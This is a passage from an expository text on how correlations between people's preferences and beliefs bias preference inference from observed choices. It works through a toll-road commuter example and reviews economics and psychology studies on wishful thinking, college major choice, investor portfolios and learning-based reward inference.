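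|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 88% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 88% | 73% |

The error in the predicted log-odds is $-\rho$ times the change in a person's belief. The pooled model therefore predicts well for people who keep their beliefs and for newcomers from the same population, but badly for people whose beliefs change most. A road authority would most want to know about this last group before paying for an information campaign.

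This forecast fails because a commuter's dislike of the toll stays the same when she hears the news. If people instead resent the toll because they think the road is useless, learning that it is useful also reduces their resentment. In that case $c_i$ falls to 0.4 for everyone, the log-odds are 2.0, and the pooled forecast is right even though the estimate of $u$ is wrong. The harm from the correlation depends on its cause as well as its size.

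The relationship between dislike and belief doesn't have to be exact. If the dislike also varies for unrelated reasons, the points scatter around the line, but the slope still approaches $u - \rho$, where

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Cov}(c_i, d_i)}{\text{Var}(d_i)}$$

The variance of beliefs is in the denominator, so a given covariance does more damage in a group whose beliefs are similar.

### When the value of punctuality varies instead

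People who expect more of the toll road may also care more about being on time. Let the dislike of the toll be the same for everyone, and let

$$u_i = u + \kappa\,(d_i - \bar d)$$

If beliefs are spread symmetrically around their mean, the regression returns $u + \kappa \bar d$, the average value of punctuality plus the slope $\kappa$ times the mean belief. With $u = 4$, $\kappa = 5$ and $\bar d = 0.3$, the estimate is 5.5. If beliefs are skewed, the estimate also includes $\kappa$ times the third central moment of beliefs divided by their variance. When both kinds of correlation are present and beliefs are symmetric, the estimate is $u - \rho + \kappa \bar d$, so the two biases can add up or cancel out.

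An observer could in principle detect this correlation, because the log-odds now contain the square of $d_i$ and so follow a curve instead of a straight line. Suppose half the commuters have a belief of 0.5 and half have a belief of 0.1. Their log-odds are 1.5 and $-0.7$, and the line through those points has $u = 5.5$ and $c = 1.25$. For someone with a belief of 0.3, the line predicts log-odds of 0.4, but the true value is 0.2. With 100 mornings of data on one such person, the standard error is about as large as that gap, so the observer would need many people with middling beliefs to detect the curve. Even then, the curve could have another cause, such as people with extreme beliefs exaggerating them when answering a survey.

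### Correlated differences in longer problems

In a sequential problem, one reward can fit two people with different rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ if the observer can shape each reward, under its owner's own beliefs, into the same third reward:

$$r_1(s,a) + F_1(s,a) = r_2(s,a) + F_2(s,a), \qquad F_i(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T_i}[h_i(s')] - h_i(s)$$

Neither shaping changes its owner's behaviour, so the third reward explains both people perfectly, though neither of them has it.

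In the toll road example, a pooled model can fit any two commuters with different beliefs, whether or not they share any preferences, because the lines of $u$ and $c$ that fit each woman's choices will cross somewhere. Differences in preferences are easier to detect in larger problems. With ten states and five actions, a reward consists of 50 numbers. If the two people satisfy the rank condition, the differences in reward that a pooled model can absorb have only 19 dimensions, so an arbitrary difference in preferences will usually leave a misfit. With ten states and two actions, a reward consists of 20 numbers and the absorbable differences still have 19 dimensions, so almost any difference can go undetected.

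### Putting limits on the bias

An observer who can't rule out a correlation may still be able to limit it. In the first example, the data show that $u - \rho = 6$, so if other evidence puts $\rho$ between $-3$ and 0, then $u$ is between 3 and 6. This also gives a range for the commuter who learns that the advantage is 0.6 instead of 0.1. Her log-odds of taking the toll road start at $-1$ and rise by $0.5u$, so she will take it on between 62% and 88% of mornings.

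*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) reviews economists' general theory of such ranges. The theory starts from the weakest assumptions and shows how each further assumption narrows the set of values that fit the data. Molinari contrasts this with sensitivity analysis, which starts from a model that gives a single answer and examines how that answer changes as the analyst relaxes the more suspect assumptions. The calculation with $\rho$ is a sensitivity analysis, since assuming shared preferences amounts to assuming that $\rho = 0$. In both approaches, the range is only as good as the evidence about $\rho$, and that evidence depends on how preferences and beliefs come to be related.

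### Believing what is comfortable

A commuter who hates paying tolls may persuade herself that the free road is just as fast. This would make $\rho$ negative, as in the first example, because the people who most dislike the toll would have the lowest $d_i$.

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested whether people deceive themselves in this way. Participants said which of two types of pattern they saw, for instance whether a striped patch tilted left or right. One type carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock in the first experiment, and of losing money in the later ones. Participants could earn a bonus for a correct answer, and their answers did not affect the shock or the loss, so the best strategy was to be accurate.

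Across the first four experiments, with 1,114 participants, people correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns but 69.8% of the threatening ones. If both types came up equally often, people reported the threatening type about 46% of the time instead of 50%. The gap in accuracy was 4 percentage points in the experiment with shocks and ranged from 4 to 17 in the three with losses.

In the theory that Engelmann and colleagues set out, a person chooses her belief by trading off comfort against accuracy. She lowers her estimate of the chance that she saw the threatening pattern by

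$$\frac{a\,q\,Z}{M + 2k}$$

where $a$ is how much anxiety affects her, $q$ is the chance that the threatening pattern leads to harm, $Z$ is how bad the harm is to her, $M$ is the prize for accuracy, and $k$ is the mental cost of self-deception, which is higher when the evidence is clear. A belief of this kind depends directly on a preference. The worse an outcome would be for someone, the less likely she thinks it is.

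The experiments supported only part of this formula. As predicted, the effect was larger when the pattern was hard to see. In the experiment with shocks, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2.4 for the easiest. But raising the accuracy prize from €1 to €20 did not significantly reduce the effect. Larger prizes reduced it only in a task where participants could take their time and count coloured dots, and only for those whom the prize led to make more effort.

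The result on $Z$ is the most relevant to pooling because it comes closest to showing whether stronger preferences distort beliefs more. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, average anxiety rose from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but the gap in accuracy grew by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. If people deceive themselves by about the same amount whatever is at stake, wishful thinking produces a shared error rather than a correlation between preferences and beliefs.

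There was some evidence of a correlation, however. People who reported more anxiety tended to show more wishful thinking. Individual differences were also fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.5 between people's wishful thinking in one half of the trials and the other. Some participants had the opposite bias and saw threats too often.

The effect also seems to be limited to bad outcomes. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, it appeared again when people could lose money, but when they could gain money they were slightly pessimistic. Engelmann and colleagues think this may explain why earlier laboratory studies, most of which used gains, had mixed results. One of those studies found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and another found no sign of it when people updated their beliefs about winning prizes. A meta-analysis found that people's predictions were wishful but their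 stated probabilities were not, which is somewhat reassuring for an observer who asks commuters for probabilities. But Engelmann and colleagues also cite a study in which paying football fans up to $50 for accuracy failed to correct their excessive optimism about their own team.

On the toll road, an effect of this size biases the estimate of $u$ slightly if beliefs vary widely within each group, but greatly if they are nearly the same. Suppose half the commuters have $c_i = 0.5$ and half have $c_i = 1.5$, and that wishful thinking lowers the second group's beliefs by 0.04 relative to the first's. If beliefs also vary within each group with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $\rho$ is about $-0.25$ and the observer estimates $u$ at 4.25 instead of 4. If that standard deviation is only 0.02, then $\rho$ is $-12.5$ and the estimate is 16.5.

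Wishful thinking can also bias the estimate downwards. Suppose a woman has a 0.7 chance of being late on the free road and a 0.2 chance on the toll road, but dreads being late so much that she believes both chances are half as large. She then thinks the toll road lowers her chance of being late by 0.25, when it actually lowers it by 0.5. If the people who care most about punctuality do this most, $\kappa$ is negative and the pooled estimate of $u$ is too low. An observer therefore can't correct for wishful thinking without knowing which beliefs people distort.

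### Liking a subject and expecting it to pay

University students are a clearer case of correlation between tastes and expectations. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, asked undergraduates at New York University what they expected to earn with a degree in each of several subjects, and how likely they were to graduate in each. Students who expected a subject to pay more than other students did were more likely to plan on taking it. But this comparison does not account for differences in how much students like the subject.

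Wiswall and Zafar then gave the students accurate figures for earnings in the population and used the resulting changes in each student's beliefs and plans to remove the influence of fixed tastes. They report that the estimates from the simple comparison were "severely biased upward" because unobserved tastes and expected earnings were positively correlated. Tastes were the dominant influence on the choice of subject. In the fuller model fitted to these changes, a 10% rise in a subject's expected earnings made a student only about 0.3% to 0.7% more likely to choose it.

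This is the same mistake as estimating $u = 6$ when the true value is 4. Expected earnings correspond to the toll road's advantage, and liking a subject corresponds to not minding the toll. An adviser who relied on the simple comparison would expect salary information to redirect many more students than it would.

Some of what Wiswall and Zafar count as taste may be belief. The taste term in their model covers everything about a subject that they do not measure separately, including how much students expect to enjoy the jobs it leads to. A student who expects engineers to be well paid may also expect their work to be interesting. If so, two of her beliefs are correlated, and her preferences may be no different from anyone else's. The bias in the estimated effect of earnings is the same whether beliefs about earnings are correlated with tastes or with other beliefs, but in the second case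 the observer could reduce it by asking about more beliefs.

Random errors in the students' answers might also explain part of the gap between the two estimates. Subtracting a student's earlier answer from a later one removes the fixed part of the belief but not the errors, so errors usually bias estimates based on changes toward zero more than estimates based on a single survey.

*The Role of Heterogeneous Risk Preferences, Discount Rates, and Earnings Expectations* (Patnaik, Venator and colleagues, 2020) combines students' beliefs about earnings with survey measures of their risk attitudes and patience. Measuring those preferences separately removes them from the unexplained taste for a subject, so an analyst no longer has to assume they are unrelated to beliefs.

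### Learning by doing what one likes

Preferences can also shape beliefs through experience. Wiswall and Zafar found that students who ranked their own ability in a subject highly also tended to expect higher earnings from it. Someone who enjoys mathematics does more of it, gets better at it and may be right to expect a good salary. Her actions have different consequences from those of a student who has avoided the subject for years. The correlation they found doesn't show that enjoyment came first, since students may also come to enjoy what they are already good at.

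Experience on the toll road could produce exactly the correlation in the first example. Suppose the road's true advantage is 0.5 and all newcomers believe it is 0.1. Half of them have $c_i = 0.6$ and initially take the toll road on 45% of mornings. The other half have $c_i = 1.4$ and take it on 27%, so the first group gathers evidence faster. If an observer collects data when the first group has learned the truth and the second still believes the advantage is 0.1, the regression gives $u = 6$ and $c = 1.6$.

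This correlation should fade as the second group catches up. It would last longer if people disliked the toll enough to avoid the road altogether, because they would never find out that they were wrong about it. But people who overestimate the road will use it and discover their mistake. When people can avoid an activity, the remaining errors should therefore be concentrated among those who like it least, and lean towards pessimism.

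### Belonging to the same group

People who spend time together may come to share both values and beliefs. Members of a cycling club may dislike motorways and hear from one another that motorways are always jammed. Supporters of a political party may differ from their opponents both in what they want from a tax and in what they expect it to do. An observer who pools data from members and non-members of such groups will then find a correlation between preferences and beliefs, even if nobody's preferences directly affect their beliefs.

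Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, a working paper revised in 2020, found that characteristics such as age and region only weakly predict what investors believe. This suggests that well-known social groups are not the main source of differences in belief among investors. The asset manager Vanguard surveyed its American clients every two months about the returns they expected from shares, and the researchers linked 46,419 responses from 2017 to 2020 to the clients' investments. The answers varied widely, with a tenth of responses putting the next year's return at $-1\%$ or less and a tenth putting it at 10% or more.

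Lasting differences between individuals accounted for between 40% and 60% of the variation in beliefs, while changes in the average belief over time accounted for only about 5%. Yet gender, age, wealth, region, past returns, confidence and how often people checked their accounts together explained only a small part of the differences in belief. Giglio and colleagues found evidence that errors in the answers were not the reason these factors explained so little.

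After controlling for beliefs and the other characteristics, clients over 70 held about 20 percentage points less of their portfolio in shares than clients under 40. Age was therefore clearly related to choices, and perhaps to preferences, but it can't have created a strong correlation between preferences and beliefs if it explains so little of the variation in beliefs.

The finding about account checking is also relevant to learning by experience. If people who enjoy following the market came to hold very different views of it, how often they logged in should have predicted their beliefs better than it did. Experience might still make their beliefs more accurate without making them more optimistic or pessimistic on average.

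The lasting differences in investors' beliefs that the characteristics listed by Giglio and colleagues don't explain could still be correlated with risk aversion. Those characteristics do not include political allegiance, which could well affect both values and beliefs.

### Getting into the data

Even if preferences and beliefs are unrelated in the population, they can be correlated among the people an observer sees. Suppose that commuters believe in an advantage of 0.5 or 0.1, that their dislike of the toll is 0.2 or 1.8, and that all four combinations are equally common. With $u = 4$, their log-odds are:

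| | Dislike of the toll 0.2 | Dislike of the toll 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Belief 0.1 | 0.2 | $-1.4$ |

In the whole population, the average log-odds are 1.0 for people whose belief is 0.5 and $-0.6$ for people whose belief is 0.1. The regression correctly returns $u = 4$, with an average $c$ of 1.

Suppose the toll company provides the data and keeps records only on regular customers, who use the road on more than half of mornings. This removes the commuters whose belief is 0.1 and who strongly dislike the toll, so everyone left with that belief dislikes it only mildly. The commuters whose belief is 0.5 still vary in how much they dislike it. Among the people in the data, $\rho$ is $+2$, and the regression returns $u = 2$ and $c = 0$. The observer concludes that the customers care half as much about punctuality as they actually do, and that they don't mind the toll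 at all.

A similar filter applies to any dataset of people who have chosen to do something. Ameriks, Kézdi and colleagues studied 4,414 households with Vanguard accounts, 4,323 of which owned shares (*Heterogeneity in Expectations, Risk Tolerance, and Household Stock Shares*, 2020). A person who expects shares to do badly will usually own them only if she doesn't mind risk. Among shareholders, pessimists may therefore be more tolerant of risk than optimists, even if the same isn't true of the general public.

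Surveys add further selection because some people choose not to take part. In the study by Giglio and colleagues, only 2.5% to 4% of clients answered when Vanguard first contacted them. Participants had an average of $520,000 invested with Vanguard, compared with $254,000 for non-participants, and logged in about twice as often. Engelmann and colleagues suspect that selection also affected their first experiment. The invitation mentioned electric shocks, so it may have attracted people who were relatively comfortable with them, which could be why wishful thinking was weaker there than in the second experiment. These examples show that selection is common and can be strong, but measuring the correlation it creates would require knowing the preferences and beliefs of the people who did not take part.

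### When choices respond weakly to stated beliefs

A positive $\rho$ makes choices look less sensitive to beliefs than they are. Studies find that investors' choices respond surprisingly little to their stated beliefs, but the evidence points mainly to other causes.

Giglio and colleagues found that when one investor expected a return one percentage point higher than another, she held only about 0.7 percentage points more of her portfolio in shares. They compared this with a 1969 model by the economist Robert Merton, in which an investor's best share of risky assets is

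$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - R_f}{A \cdot \text{Var}[R]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the return she expects from shares, $R_f$ is the return on a safe investment, $\text{Var}[R]$ is the variance of share returns and $A$ measures her aversion to risk. Share returns have a standard deviation of about 20% a year, so an investor with $A = 4$ should hold 6.25 percentage points more in shares for each extra percentage point of expected return. $A$ would have to be about 36 to explain the observed response, but experimental estimates are usually between 3 and 10.

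An analyst who trusted the model and the stated beliefs, and assumed that everyone shared the same preferences, would conclude that these investors were extraordinarily risk-averse, with $A$ near 36. But people that risk-averse would own hardly any shares, and the average respondent kept 67.5% of her portfolio in them.

In principle, a correlation between optimism and risk aversion could explain why portfolios respond so weakly to beliefs. Suppose one investor expects shares to beat the safe return by 3 percentage points and another expects them to beat it by 9. By Merton's formula, both will hold the same fraction of their portfolio in shares, say 67.5%, if the optimist is three times as averse to risk as the pessimist. An analyst who looked only at these two would think that beliefs had no effect on portfolios.

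Ameriks and colleagues could examine this explanation because they measured risk tolerance, expected returns and shareholdings in the same households. They measured risk tolerance by asking people to choose between a certain level of spending and an even chance of doubling it or cutting it by some percentage. Households held more in shares if they expected higher returns, saw less risk or were more tolerant of risk. The relative sizes of these effects agreed with the theory, but all of them were far too small. Correcting for errors in the survey answers doubled them, but they were still only about 5% of what the theory predicts.

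This analysis accounts for risk tolerance, so a correlation between beliefs and the risk tolerance measured by the survey can't explain why beliefs have such a small effect. Giglio and colleagues also conclude, from an earlier version of the work, that differences in risk aversion aren't enough to explain the weak response. All three effects shrink together, which also suggests a cause that weakens every influence on the portfolio, much as a higher noise level shrinks both $u$ and $c$ for a commuter. Beliefs could still be linked to preferences that the gambles fail to capture, such as enjoying the stock market.

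Giglio and colleagues first considered random errors in the stated beliefs. The survey asked about expected returns in two ways, and using both answers to correct for these errors raised the response from 0.69 to 1.18. They then applied the same correction when comparing investors who differed in how easily or readily they could act on their beliefs.

| Group of investors | Extra points in shares per extra point of expected return |
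|---|---|
| Trade less than 0.5% of their portfolio a month | 0.74 |
| Trade more than 4% a month | 1.76 |
| Log in less than once a month | 1.05 |
| Log in at least seven times a month | 1.64 |
| Low confidence in their beliefs | 0.81 |
| Extremely confident | 1.45 |
| Trade often, log in often and are extremely confident | 3.55 |

The last figure is much closer to Merton's, but few investors met all three conditions. Its standard error is 1.33, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6. Investors who trade often may also differ from others in their preferences. Comparing the same person's accounts under different tax rules avoids this problem. Some clients had both an ordinary account and one in which they could sell shares without paying tax on the gain. Their response was 1.20 in the ordinary account and 1.42 in the other.

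Changes over time support the same conclusion. A change in an investor's beliefs did little to predict whether she would trade, but if she did trade, it helped predict whether she bought or sold and how much. A fixed preference can make an optimist hold fewer shares than her beliefs suggest, but it can't explain why her trades follow the changes in her beliefs.

In pooled data on commuters, inertia and correlation can produce the same regression slope. Suppose the slope is 2. The commuters may all have $u = 4$ but, out of habit, act on only half of the advantage they say they expect. Or they may act on all of it, with $\rho = 2$. If news raises everyone's belief by 0.1, the log-odds will rise by 0.2 in the first case and by 0.4 in the second. An observer who wrongly assumes inertia will therefore underestimate how much the news changes people's behaviour, while one who wrongly assumes correlation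 will expect a change that comes late or not at all.

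## How to test for shared preferences and separate correlated differences

An observer who pools people with different preferences may notice the mistake, because no single reward fits them all. Suppose the observer knows what two people believe, and let $\delta = r_1 - r_2$ be the difference between their true rewards. A pooled model fits both people perfectly if shaping each one's reward under her own beliefs can produce the same third reward. Rearranging that condition gives the differences that go unnoticed. They are exactly those of the form

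$$\delta(s,a) = \big(w_1(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T_1}[w_1(s')]\big) - \big(w_2(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T_2}[w_2(s')]\big)$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ can be any functions of the state.

To test for other differences, the observer can use the stacked equations from which Rolland and colleagues recover the reward. Each equation relates the two people's unknown values to the log ratio of their choice probabilities. The observer looks for weights that cancel all the unknown values when the weighted equations are added. This leaves a weighted sum of the log ratios, which must be zero if the two people share a reward. Each independent set of weights gives one test.

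With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 equations. If the two people satisfy the rank condition, finding their values uses 199 of these and leaves 201 as tests. With only 2 actions, there are 200 equations, which leaves one test. A typical difference in preferences would still fail that test if the data were perfect, but the pooled model fits nearly all of the difference. If the difference points in a random direction, about 71% of its length remains as misfit with 4 actions, but only about 7% with 2 actions, which sampling error could easily hide.

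Adding a third person helps a great deal because the first two people's choices determine the shared reward up to a constant. The observer can then predict everything the third person should do. Her choices add 100 tests in the problem with 2 actions and 300 in the one with 4.

People who agree about the world can help test whether a reward is shared, but they don't help identify it. If two people have the same beliefs, patience and noise level, sharing a reward means they must behave identically. With 100 states and 4 actions, this gives 300 tests. Two commuters who both think the toll road adds 0.5 but use it at different rates can't have the same $u$ and $c$. An observer who can choose whom to study should therefore include some people who agree, to test the assumption, and some who disagree, to identify the reward.

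In the toll-road example, one test compares commuters with beliefs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If they share preferences, the middle commuter's log-odds must equal the average of the other two commuters' log-odds. With 100 mornings of data on each person, the estimated difference between the middle commuter's log-odds and that average has a standard error of about 0.25. If the middle commuter's dislike of the toll were 0.5 instead of 1, a conventional 5% test would detect the difference in preferences only about half the time.

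A failed test can also mean that the observer has someone's belief or noise level wrong.

### Differences that no number of people can reveal

The correlated commuters from the previous section, with $u = 4$ and $c_i = 1.6 - 2d_i$, pass this test no matter how many of them the observer checks.

The same thing can happen in any sequential problem. Take a reward $r$ and any function $h$ of the state, and suppose that person $i$'s reward is

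$$r_i(s,a) = r(s,a) + h(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T_i}[h(s')]$$

A single reward $r$ perfectly explains the behaviour of everyone whose reward differs from $r$ only by a shaping under their own beliefs, however many such people there are. In this population, how much people like an action depends on where they think it leads. A commuter who minds the toll less because she expects to arrive on time makes the same choices as one who cares more about punctuality.

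The two commuters will behave differently only if their beliefs change and their feelings about the toll do not. The observer therefore needs to see someone's beliefs change, or to find other evidence of how preferences and beliefs are related.

### Testing without knowing anyone's beliefs

Some tests work even if the observer doesn't know what anyone believes. Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, studied groups who repeatedly choose between two options using the same information, such as judges who hear the same evidence. Which option is better depends on a hidden state with two possible values. In the basic model, everyone holds the same belief about that state at any given time, but their preferences can differ. Each person chooses the first option whenever the belief exceeds her personal threshold, which reflects how much she minds each kind of mistake.

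This model rules out only one pattern of choices, which Deb and Renou call a cycle. Suppose Ann votes to convict one defendant and Bea votes to acquit, but they swap votes on a second defendant. Ann's votes imply that the evidence was stronger in the first case, and Bea's imply that it was stronger in the second. If Ann and Bea hold the same beliefs, these can't both be true. Deb and Renou prove that the model can explain any set of choices that contains no cycle.

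Deb and Renou apply the test to discrimination in hiring. In an invented example, two employers read the same six applications, three from men and three from women. The first employer invites one man whom the second rejects, and the second invites one woman whom the first rejects. This is a cycle, so the employers can't share beliefs about every applicant and each apply a single threshold to both sexes. There is no cycle among the men alone or among the women alone. If the employers share beliefs, the first has a lower threshold than the second for men and a higher one for women, which Deb and Renou treat as suggestive evidence of taste-based discrimination. The same decisions could also come from two employers with identical preferences who have different beliefs about how productive the applicants are.

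If people receive private information, the observer can learn much less. Deb and Renou first assume that everyone agrees on whether each piece of news is good or bad, though not on how strong it is. If the state never changes, their model rules out only cycles between consecutive periods. Any choices without such a cycle are consistent with every possible set of thresholds, including identical ones, so the observer learns nothing about preferences from them. If the state can change, the model is consistent with every possible set of choices.

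Letting people start with different beliefs has less drastic consequences. Deb and Renou also considered people who share preferences and see the same news but begin with different priors. If the state never changes, such people can make exactly the same sets of choices as people with shared beliefs and different preferences, because the same news shifts everyone's log-odds for the state by the same amount. Ann may vote to convict more readily than Bea because she started out more suspicious or because she minds acquitting the guilty more, and we can't tell which from any series of votes.

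If the state can change, different priors can explain more than different preferences can, though not every pattern of choices. Deb and Renou state this result without printing the proof. Suppose roadworks alternate daily between two roads, and two commuters who both want to avoid them disagree about where they started. One takes the first road today and the second tomorrow, and the other does the opposite. These choices form a cycle, so they can't come from people with the same beliefs and different preferences. Data on votes or journeys can therefore sometimes show that beliefs must differ, but different priors could also explain anything that different preferences could.

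These tests need only a few observed choices, but they assume that people never choose at random. The soft-optimal commuters in the toll-road example would soon produce a cycle by chance, even if they agreed about everything.

### Changing beliefs with information

An experimenter can break the link between preferences and beliefs by giving people information. Take the commuter who believes in an advantage of 0.5 and has $c_i = 0.6$. Her log-odds are 1.4. If the road authority convinces her that the advantage is 0.3, they fall to 0.6. Her belief has fallen by 0.2 and her log-odds by 0.8, so

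$$u = \frac{1.4 - 0.6}{0.5 - 0.3} = 4$$

Her dislike of the toll is the same before and after the news, so it cancels. Once the observer knows $u$, she can also use the commuter's log-odds to find $c_i = 0.6$. For the commuter whose initial belief was 0.1, the same message raises the log-odds from $-1$ to $-0.2$, which again gives $u = 4$, with $c_i = 1.4$. The observer now has the correct preferences for both women and can see how their dislike of the toll is related to their beliefs. The pooled regression had incorrectly estimated $u$ as 6.

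The result for one person is imprecise. With 100 mornings of data before the news and 100 after, the estimate of $u$ for the first commuter has a standard error of about 1.6. But the observer can average over many people without assuming that they feel the same about tolls. With 50 commuters of each kind, the standard error falls to about 0.16.

The observer should give the information to a random half of the group, because other things may change at the same time. If petrol becomes more expensive and this raises everyone's log-odds by 0.2, the first commuter's log-odds will fall by only 0.6, and the observer will estimate $u$ at 3. The log-odds of the people who didn't get the information will rise by 0.2, so the observer can subtract that rise from the first commuter's change.

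The observer has to ask people what they believed beforehand and look at each belief group separately, because comparing the average behaviour of the two halves can hide the effect of the information. If half the informed commuters started with a belief of 0.5 and half with 0.1, telling them all 0.3 raises the second group's log-odds by as much as it lowers the first group's. The average log-odds don't change, so it would look as if nobody cared about the information.

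An experiment also measures preferences only for people whose beliefs it changes. Suppose commuters whose belief is 0.5 have $u_i = 5$ and those whose belief is 0.1 have $u_i = 3$. Telling everyone the figure is 0.3 changes both groups' beliefs and gives the correct average of 4. Telling everyone it is 0.5 changes only the second group's beliefs, so the estimate is 3.

This method, which Wiswall and Zafar used with students, assumes the observer knows how far beliefs moved. If the first commuter only half trusts the road authority, she may lower her belief from 0.5 to 0.4 instead of 0.3. Her log-odds then fall by 0.4, and an observer who assumes she accepted the figure will estimate $u$ at 2. Asking for her belief again after she sees the official figure would help, unless she repeats the figure without believing it.

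The message may also change beliefs that the observer didn't ask about. A commuter who learns that the toll road saves less time than she thought may conclude that it is crowded, and therefore more dangerous. If her fear of accidents lowers her log-odds by a further 0.2, the observer will estimate $u$ at 5.

Finally, the message may affect preferences directly, as in the earlier case of commuters who resent the toll because they think the road is useless. The first commuter's log-odds then fall to 0.2, and the experiment gives an estimate of 6, the same as the pooled regression. That estimate overstates how much she cares about punctuality, but a road authority that only wants to plan an information campaign can still use it without knowing which of the two explanations is right.

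An experiment can test a pooled model as well as replace it. The observer fits the model to people who received no information, then uses it to predict how people who did receive information will react. For the first commuter, the pooled model predicts that log-odds will fall from 1.4 to 0.2, but they fall only to 0.6. This error reveals a correlation that the observer could not have detected from commuters whose beliefs stayed the same, however many there were. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), whose model, fitted to the control group of a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Passing such a test is much better evidence for a model than fitting the data used to estimate it, though it covers only the kind of change that the experiment made.

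### Comparing several options for one person

Without an experiment, the observer can ask each commuter about several toll roads. Suppose two roads have equal tolls, and the first commuter believes their advantages are 0.5 and 0.4. Her log-odds are 1.4 for the first road and 1.0 for the second. Dividing the 0.4 difference in log-odds by the 0.1 difference in believed advantage gives $u = 4$. Each person's dislike of tolls cancels out of her own comparison, so the method works even if people who dislike tolls have unusual beliefs about toll roads in general.

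This works if she has no other reason to prefer one of the roads. If she likes the scenery on the first road and has persuaded herself that it is also faster, her beliefs about the roads are correlated with her feelings about them. The bias then returns, as it can when students choose between subjects.

### Following people as they learn

People's beliefs also change through experience, so an observer can compare a person's choices at different stages of learning. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that learners can reveal things about their rewards that experts can't.

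In the simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana, and the observer wants to know which fruit someone prefers. A learner doesn't know at first which button gives which fruit, so her first choice reveals nothing about her preference. But she will tend to press the same button again if she likes the fruit she gets, and to switch if she doesn't. Her later choices therefore reveal her preference even if both buttons give each fruit half the time, because she wrongly credits the button for the fruit she got. An expert would know that the buttons were equivalent and would press them at random, whichever fruit she preferred.

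A learner's choices can also resolve the shaping ambiguity. In the earlier example of the woman who wants to reach the office by nine, the 10 subtracted from her reward for arriving on time and the 7.2 added for the action cancel if she knows that the action gives her a 0.8 chance of arriving on time. If she judges the action by what happens when she tries it, they cancel only on average over many days. On a day when she arrives on time, the 10 is discounted to 9 and the changes add up to $7.2 - 9 = -1.8$. On a day when she is late, they add up to 7.2. After one day, she therefore has different reasons to repeat the action or try something else under the two rewards.

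Giles and Chan tested this in a simulated problem with four states and three actions. They constructed four rewards that all produce the same expert behaviour, so watching an expert could never show which reward was the true one. After watching 500 attempts by a learner whose choices were not too noisy, the observer was almost certain which reward was the true one.

In a five-by-five grid with slippery ground, the simulated learner was more informative than the expert when choices were noisy, but less informative than the expert when choices were more precise.

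The observer also has to know whether the person is learning. The grid had 25 possible rewards, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. When the observer treated a learner as an expert, the probability it gave to the true reward was barely above 4% even after 181 attempts. Mistaking an expert for a learner was about as bad. Using the right general model of learning with the wrong setting was less harmful. For a learner with a setting of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% if it assumed a setting of 0.8 or lower.

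These simulations favoured the method in two ways. The observer knew what the learners believed at the start and the general form of their learning rule. The learners also had no explicit beliefs about where their actions led, and only kept a running estimate of how well each action had turned out. With a real commuter, the observer would need to know how quickly her belief about the toll road's advantage changed. Suppose it rises from 0.1 to 0.3 over a month and her log-odds rise by 0.8. An observer who assumes that she has already discovered the true advantage of 0.5 will divide 0.8 by 0.4 instead of 0.2, and estimate $u$ at 2 instead of 4.

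Giles and Chan note that researchers often let people practise before recording their choices. This makes sense if the model assumes experts, because treating a learner as an expert causes the most error in the early choices. But it also leaves out of the data the changes in belief that would help separate preferences from beliefs. A researcher who wants to use those changes should record the early choices too, and ask people throughout what they expect.

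The method also fails if a person's preferences change while she learns, for instance if she comes to enjoy the toll road as she gets used to it. An experiment with a control group is safer, because a message takes effect quickly and the observer can compare people who received it with people who didn't.

### Putting the correlation in the model

An analyst who suspects a correlation can add $\rho$ to a hierarchical model as a parameter. But if the data cover only commuters whose beliefs stay the same, the analyst can learn that $u - \rho$ is 6 but can't tell whether $u$ is 6 and $\rho$ is 0 or $u$ is 4 and $\rho$ is $-2$.

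If the analyst's prior for $\rho$ is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for $u$ is very wide, the model will still estimate $u$ at about 6, with a standard deviation of about 1. Adding a million commuters would change neither figure noticeably. A reader could easily mistake this result for a finding that preferences and beliefs are uncorrelated, when the zero value for $\rho$ came from the prior.

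To estimate $\rho$, the analyst needs something that changes beliefs without changing preferences, such as an information experiment on part of the group. If the experiment gives $u = 4$, then $\rho$ must be $-2$, and the analyst can use that figure for everyone else. A commuter outside the experiment who believes the advantage is 0.4 should then have $c_i = 0.8$. This requires the correlation to be the same among participants as among everyone else, which is doubtful if the participants volunteered.

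A natural difference in information can serve the same purpose. Suppose that some commuters pass a sign showing current journey times and others don't. On average, those who pass it believe the advantage is 0.4 and have log-odds of 0.6, while the others believe it is 0.2 and have log-odds of $-0.2$. If the two groups have the same preferences on average, $u$ is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, regardless of how preferences and beliefs are related within each group. The assumption would fail if, for instance, people who hate being late chose to live on the road with the sign.

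### Reporting a range

If none of this is possible, the observer can still report a range for $u$, using assumptions that are easy to defend to limit it. The commuter with a belief of 0.5 has log-odds of 1.4, so $0.5u - c_i = 1.4$. If nobody enjoys paying tolls, $c_i$ can't be negative, and $u$ must be at least 2.8. If people who expect more of the toll road mind the toll no more than others do, $\rho$ is at most zero, and $u$ is at most 6.

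It may be more useful to ask how strong the correlation would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a campaign would convince the commuter who believes the advantage is 0.1 that it is 0.6, and the road authority will pay for the campaign only if she then uses the road at least half the time. Her log-odds of using the road start at $-1$ and rise by $0.5u$, so $u$ must be at least 2. It is, unless $\rho$ is below $-4$, which would require the commuter who believes the advantage is 0.5 to enjoy paying the toll. The campaign therefore meets the authority's condition, although the observer still doesn't know whether $u$ is closer to 3 or 6.

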